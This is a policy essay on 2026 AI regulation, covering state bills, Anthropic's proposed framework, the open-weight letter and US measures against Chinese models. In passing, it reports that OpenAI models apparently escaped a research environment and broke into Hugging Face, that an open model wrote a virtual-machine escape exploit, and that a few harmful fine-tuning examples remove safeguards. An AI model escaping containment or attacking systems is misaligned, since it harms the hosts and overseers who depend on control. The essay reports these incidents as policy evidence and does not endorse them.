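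The companies' behaviour the next year did not fit that charge very well. The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down models under their control. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted almost every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic objected to an early version, then decided after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

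In 2025, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. By then, Altman had changed his position and told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

Large developers opposed rules like SB 1047, which is evidence against the simplest form of the charge that such rules mainly protect them. But a company may fight a state law because it hopes for a more favourable federal one. Amodei recalled in an August 2026 post on X that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted Congress to override all state AI regulation.

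Critics now direct the charge of regulatory capture mostly at Anthropic, which asks for regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The following August he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

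In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thought the public was still better off with them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less reassuring about AI, which has only a handful of leading sellers, because training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

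### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic (2026) published its proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, in June. It would cover a developer only if the developer builds models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the computing threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes Beam, an American open-weight model that has 501 billion parameters but uses 23 billion at a time. By the same arithmetic, it would stay under the threshold until it had trained on about 72 trillion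 tokens. Computing power is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do, and Anthropic suggests that testing capability may eventually make more sense.

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Each would also have to use an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

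Anthropic is less definite about blocking dangerous models and offers lawmakers a range of options. A government agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, and could bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

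The chief executive, Amodei, used firmer wording in *Policy on the AI Exponential* than the framework does. He compared advanced models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. Sacks's warning about models queuing for approval fits this essay better than it fits the framework, which requires regular outside evaluation but does not clearly require a permit for each release.

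### Would existing safety staff become a moat?

Niels Provos, a security researcher who builds the open-source AI tool IronCurtain, made the most detailed case against the framework in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026). He points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists. If the law required all of this before a model could be released, an expense Anthropic has already accepted would become an obstacle for its competitors.

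Provos acknowledges that the thresholds spare small companies, but he thinks they start to apply just as a company becomes a serious competitor to the largest developers. The spending test could apply to a well-funded company before it has sold anything. If a capability test later replaces the computing threshold, the law would cover more developers as training becomes cheaper.

He also doubts that the framework would stop many attacks. He used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to write a complete exploit that broke out of QEMU, a program for running virtual computers. Anyone could do the same without an American company's permission. For biology, he would put the enforceable rules on DNA orders and laboratory work. Anthropic recommends those measures too, but calls them "priorities and directions rather than finished policy designs", whereas its rules for AI developers are much more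 specific.

In his August post, Amodei answered the general charge without mentioning Provos. He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. As evidence, he cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 and Anthropic's support for stricter tests of the most advanced models. He slightly overstated the SB 53 exemption, because a company with less revenue still has some duties if it trains a large enough model.

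The thresholds answer much of Provos's argument about cost. The $10 million testing rule from the earlier example would cost a company just above Anthropic's revenue threshold 2 per cent of its revenue. It would cost Anthropic, whose annualised revenue Kahn put at $65 billion in August, about 0.015 per cent. The smaller company would pay about 130 times as much relative to its revenue, but a 2 per cent cost would rarely put it out of business. Neither Provos nor Anthropic estimated what compliance would cost.

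Delay could matter more. Anthropic admits that the supply of independent evaluators is not yet mature. If the few good ones are busy with OpenAI and Google, a newcomer could wait months for a review while its model goes out of date. Publicly funded evaluators, which Anthropic supports, would help. The law could also let a developer proceed if nobody reviews its model by a deadline.

Provos has a stronger argument about equal treatment. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard, but an equally dangerous model from a company below the financial threshold would be exempt. This exemption protects small competitors but leaves a gap in public protection, which Amodei cannot fully close without giving up part of his reply to the charge of regulatory capture.

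### Kimi K3 and the open letter

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry tests and was priced much lower than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the government were reviving plans that other officials had stopped the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In July, officials also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York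 Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the letter's leader, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

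Google and OpenAI added their names to a letter supporting open-weight AI (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that nobody can control a model's weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories nevertheless argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also say that open models lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

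Amodei explained his refusal in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

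He declined to sign because he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Some of the reporting is hard to reconcile with this account. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. That may be consistent with Amodei's post, since limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals. Axios quoted an unnamed source who said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open-source models. That would contradict the post if the source meant Anthropic, but the source did not name a company.

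Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, was unconvinced. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he accused the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He argued that distillation is a way of learning from another model, much as AI companies learned from books and websites, and that calling it theft is nonsense. He noted that Anthropic itself had paid authors a large settlement for building a library of pirated books, and warned that restrictions would leave the world's developers building on non-American models.

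Masnick doubted the government's claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, and the dates partly support him. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, or distilled earlier Claude models, but it could hardly have built the whole model from Fable 5's answers.

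His headline is partly fair, because all three of Amodei's measures would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic. But a developer that trains its own model on lawfully bought chips and passes the tests could still release the weights, which it could not do under a ban. Much would depend on whether an open model could pass. Nearly all of them would fail a test of whether users can remove the safeguards.

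### Who stood to gain

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips to people who run open models, and has invested about $800 million in Beam's developer, Reflection AI |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out servers for open models, but own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed after a delay | Sell closed models and also publish some smaller open ones |
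| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but did not sign | Sells closed models and has released no open ones |
| David Sacks | Opposed limits | Invests in start-ups, which save money when models are cheap |

The first 25 signatories mostly took the positions their interests would predict, but Google and OpenAI did not. Masnick thinks these two signed because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Signing also required little of them, since the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Anthropic was accused of self-interest for refusing to sign. It could easily have avoided this by signing, so its refusal is some evidence that Amodei meant his objections.

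Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Even if he is right about the lobbying, open weights could still be dangerous.

### How good is the evidence?

A developer cannot recall published weights, and there is good evidence that users can remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Santana Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed safeguards by training a model on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to defeat current protections.

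However, the 20-cent attack was on a closed model, GPT-3.5, through a service that let OpenAI's customers train their own versions of it. Closed models are therefore vulnerable when the developer sells this kind of access. The attack also worked on Meta's open Llama 2. OpenAI can screen the training examples or withdraw the service, but Meta can do neither for a copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer.

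It is harder to show how much extra harm follows. As with any restriction, that depends on marginal risk and on how soon a similar model appears elsewhere.

An open model has helped defenders in at least one case. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. According to Provos, they ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished within hours. Kahn reports that the attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a research environment. One incident is not enough to establish that openness helps defenders more than attackers. A trusted access scheme might also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had already joined one, though few organisations know in advance that they will need to.

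Some evidence also supports the argument about concentrated power. Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and run it on ordinary servers. They would still have that model if Washington ordered another shutdown. Kahn reports that the June order was part of the reason Britain began studying what losing American models would cost its economy.

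Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but thinks open weights mostly shift it to whoever has the most chips. He is right about training and running the largest models. But open weights are more useful to a hospital or a small government that needs a modest model no one can take away.

Limits would probably hinder outside research too. A university can test a closed model's answers, but it usually needs the weights to study the model's internal workings or to check how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Nobody has measured how much useful research the limits would prevent.

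The claim that limits push users elsewhere has weaker support. Santana Gomes predicts that people denied open models would turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and smugglers. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade chip restrictions and workplace bans, but not how many would evade a limit on model weights or whether fewer people would use the models overall. His prediction is still plausible, because weights are much easier to copy than chips are to smuggle.

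### What has become law

By mid-October, the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor blacklisted their makers over distillation, according to Zhou. Blacklisting them might not have achieved much, because Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and Americans still download its models.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Passed | Large developers must disclose safety information |
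| EU AI Act | In force | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licences needed before Chinese companies can use large numbers of advanced American chips abroad |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them |
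| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Not law as of mid-October 2026 | Would bar the military from using models from ten or more Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them |
| Anthropic's framework | A company's proposal | Would require outside evaluation and might allow the government to block releases |

The computing rule may already be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai has also missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to an unnamed source. If so, distillation helped Z.ai more than Masnick's argument suggests,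 though a company that misses a release date has a reason to blame foreign companies for the delay.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees found that American businesses already use these models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. They also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and recommended building one. They compared the Chinese models to the Chinese network equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and then spent years removing.

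### Testing the proposals

A general ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. Amodei's own objection to it is convincing, because criminals can download the weights even if businesses are barred from using them. The Next Web adds that Anthropic made a similar point in June about the order against Fable 5, saying that other models had the same abilities.

The government has a better argument if it fears hidden flaws, since a model could write insecure code for the business that uses it. But the government could test for these flaws, and American models may have them too. Just Security's article recommends requiring every model, foreign or American, to pass safety tests before companies can sell or use it in the United States. If the tests work, this would exclude fewer safe models than a ban. The House committees warned, however, that ordinary tests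 may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

The TikTok ruling would not necessarily lead courts to uphold a ban either, because it rested on the risk to Americans' data, and a bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers can keep its data there.

The ban on government use is narrower and easier to defend, since a hidden flaw in a military system could be disastrous and the state may choose its own suppliers. The rule about derived models is harder to judge. Some rule of this kind makes sense because a flaw might survive further training, but it could exclude an American company that had retrained a Chinese model and tested it thoroughly. A waiver for models that pass an independent inspection would reduce this problem.

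The computing rule acts before a model exists, when a restriction can still work. Khawam (2026) makes the general point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. But the rule limits a company's computing power whether or not its next model would be dangerous, and it gives American developers of closed models more time without a cheap competitor.

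Anthropic's framework does better on most of the tests than a ban does. It names specific harms, applies to Anthropic itself, provides for annual review of who is covered, and allows appeals to a court. Its main weakness is that it has no specific provisions for open weights. An agency could order Anthropic to restrict a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, but the same order to a developer of open weights would come too late if the weights had already been released, so those models would have to be evaluated before release.

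A law could close the financial gap by requiring anyone who trains a large enough model to put it through a short capability test, with public money paying for the test for companies below the threshold. Only developers whose models proved dangerous would face the full set of duties. This would protect the public from dangerous models built by small companies without making every small company hire a compliance department.
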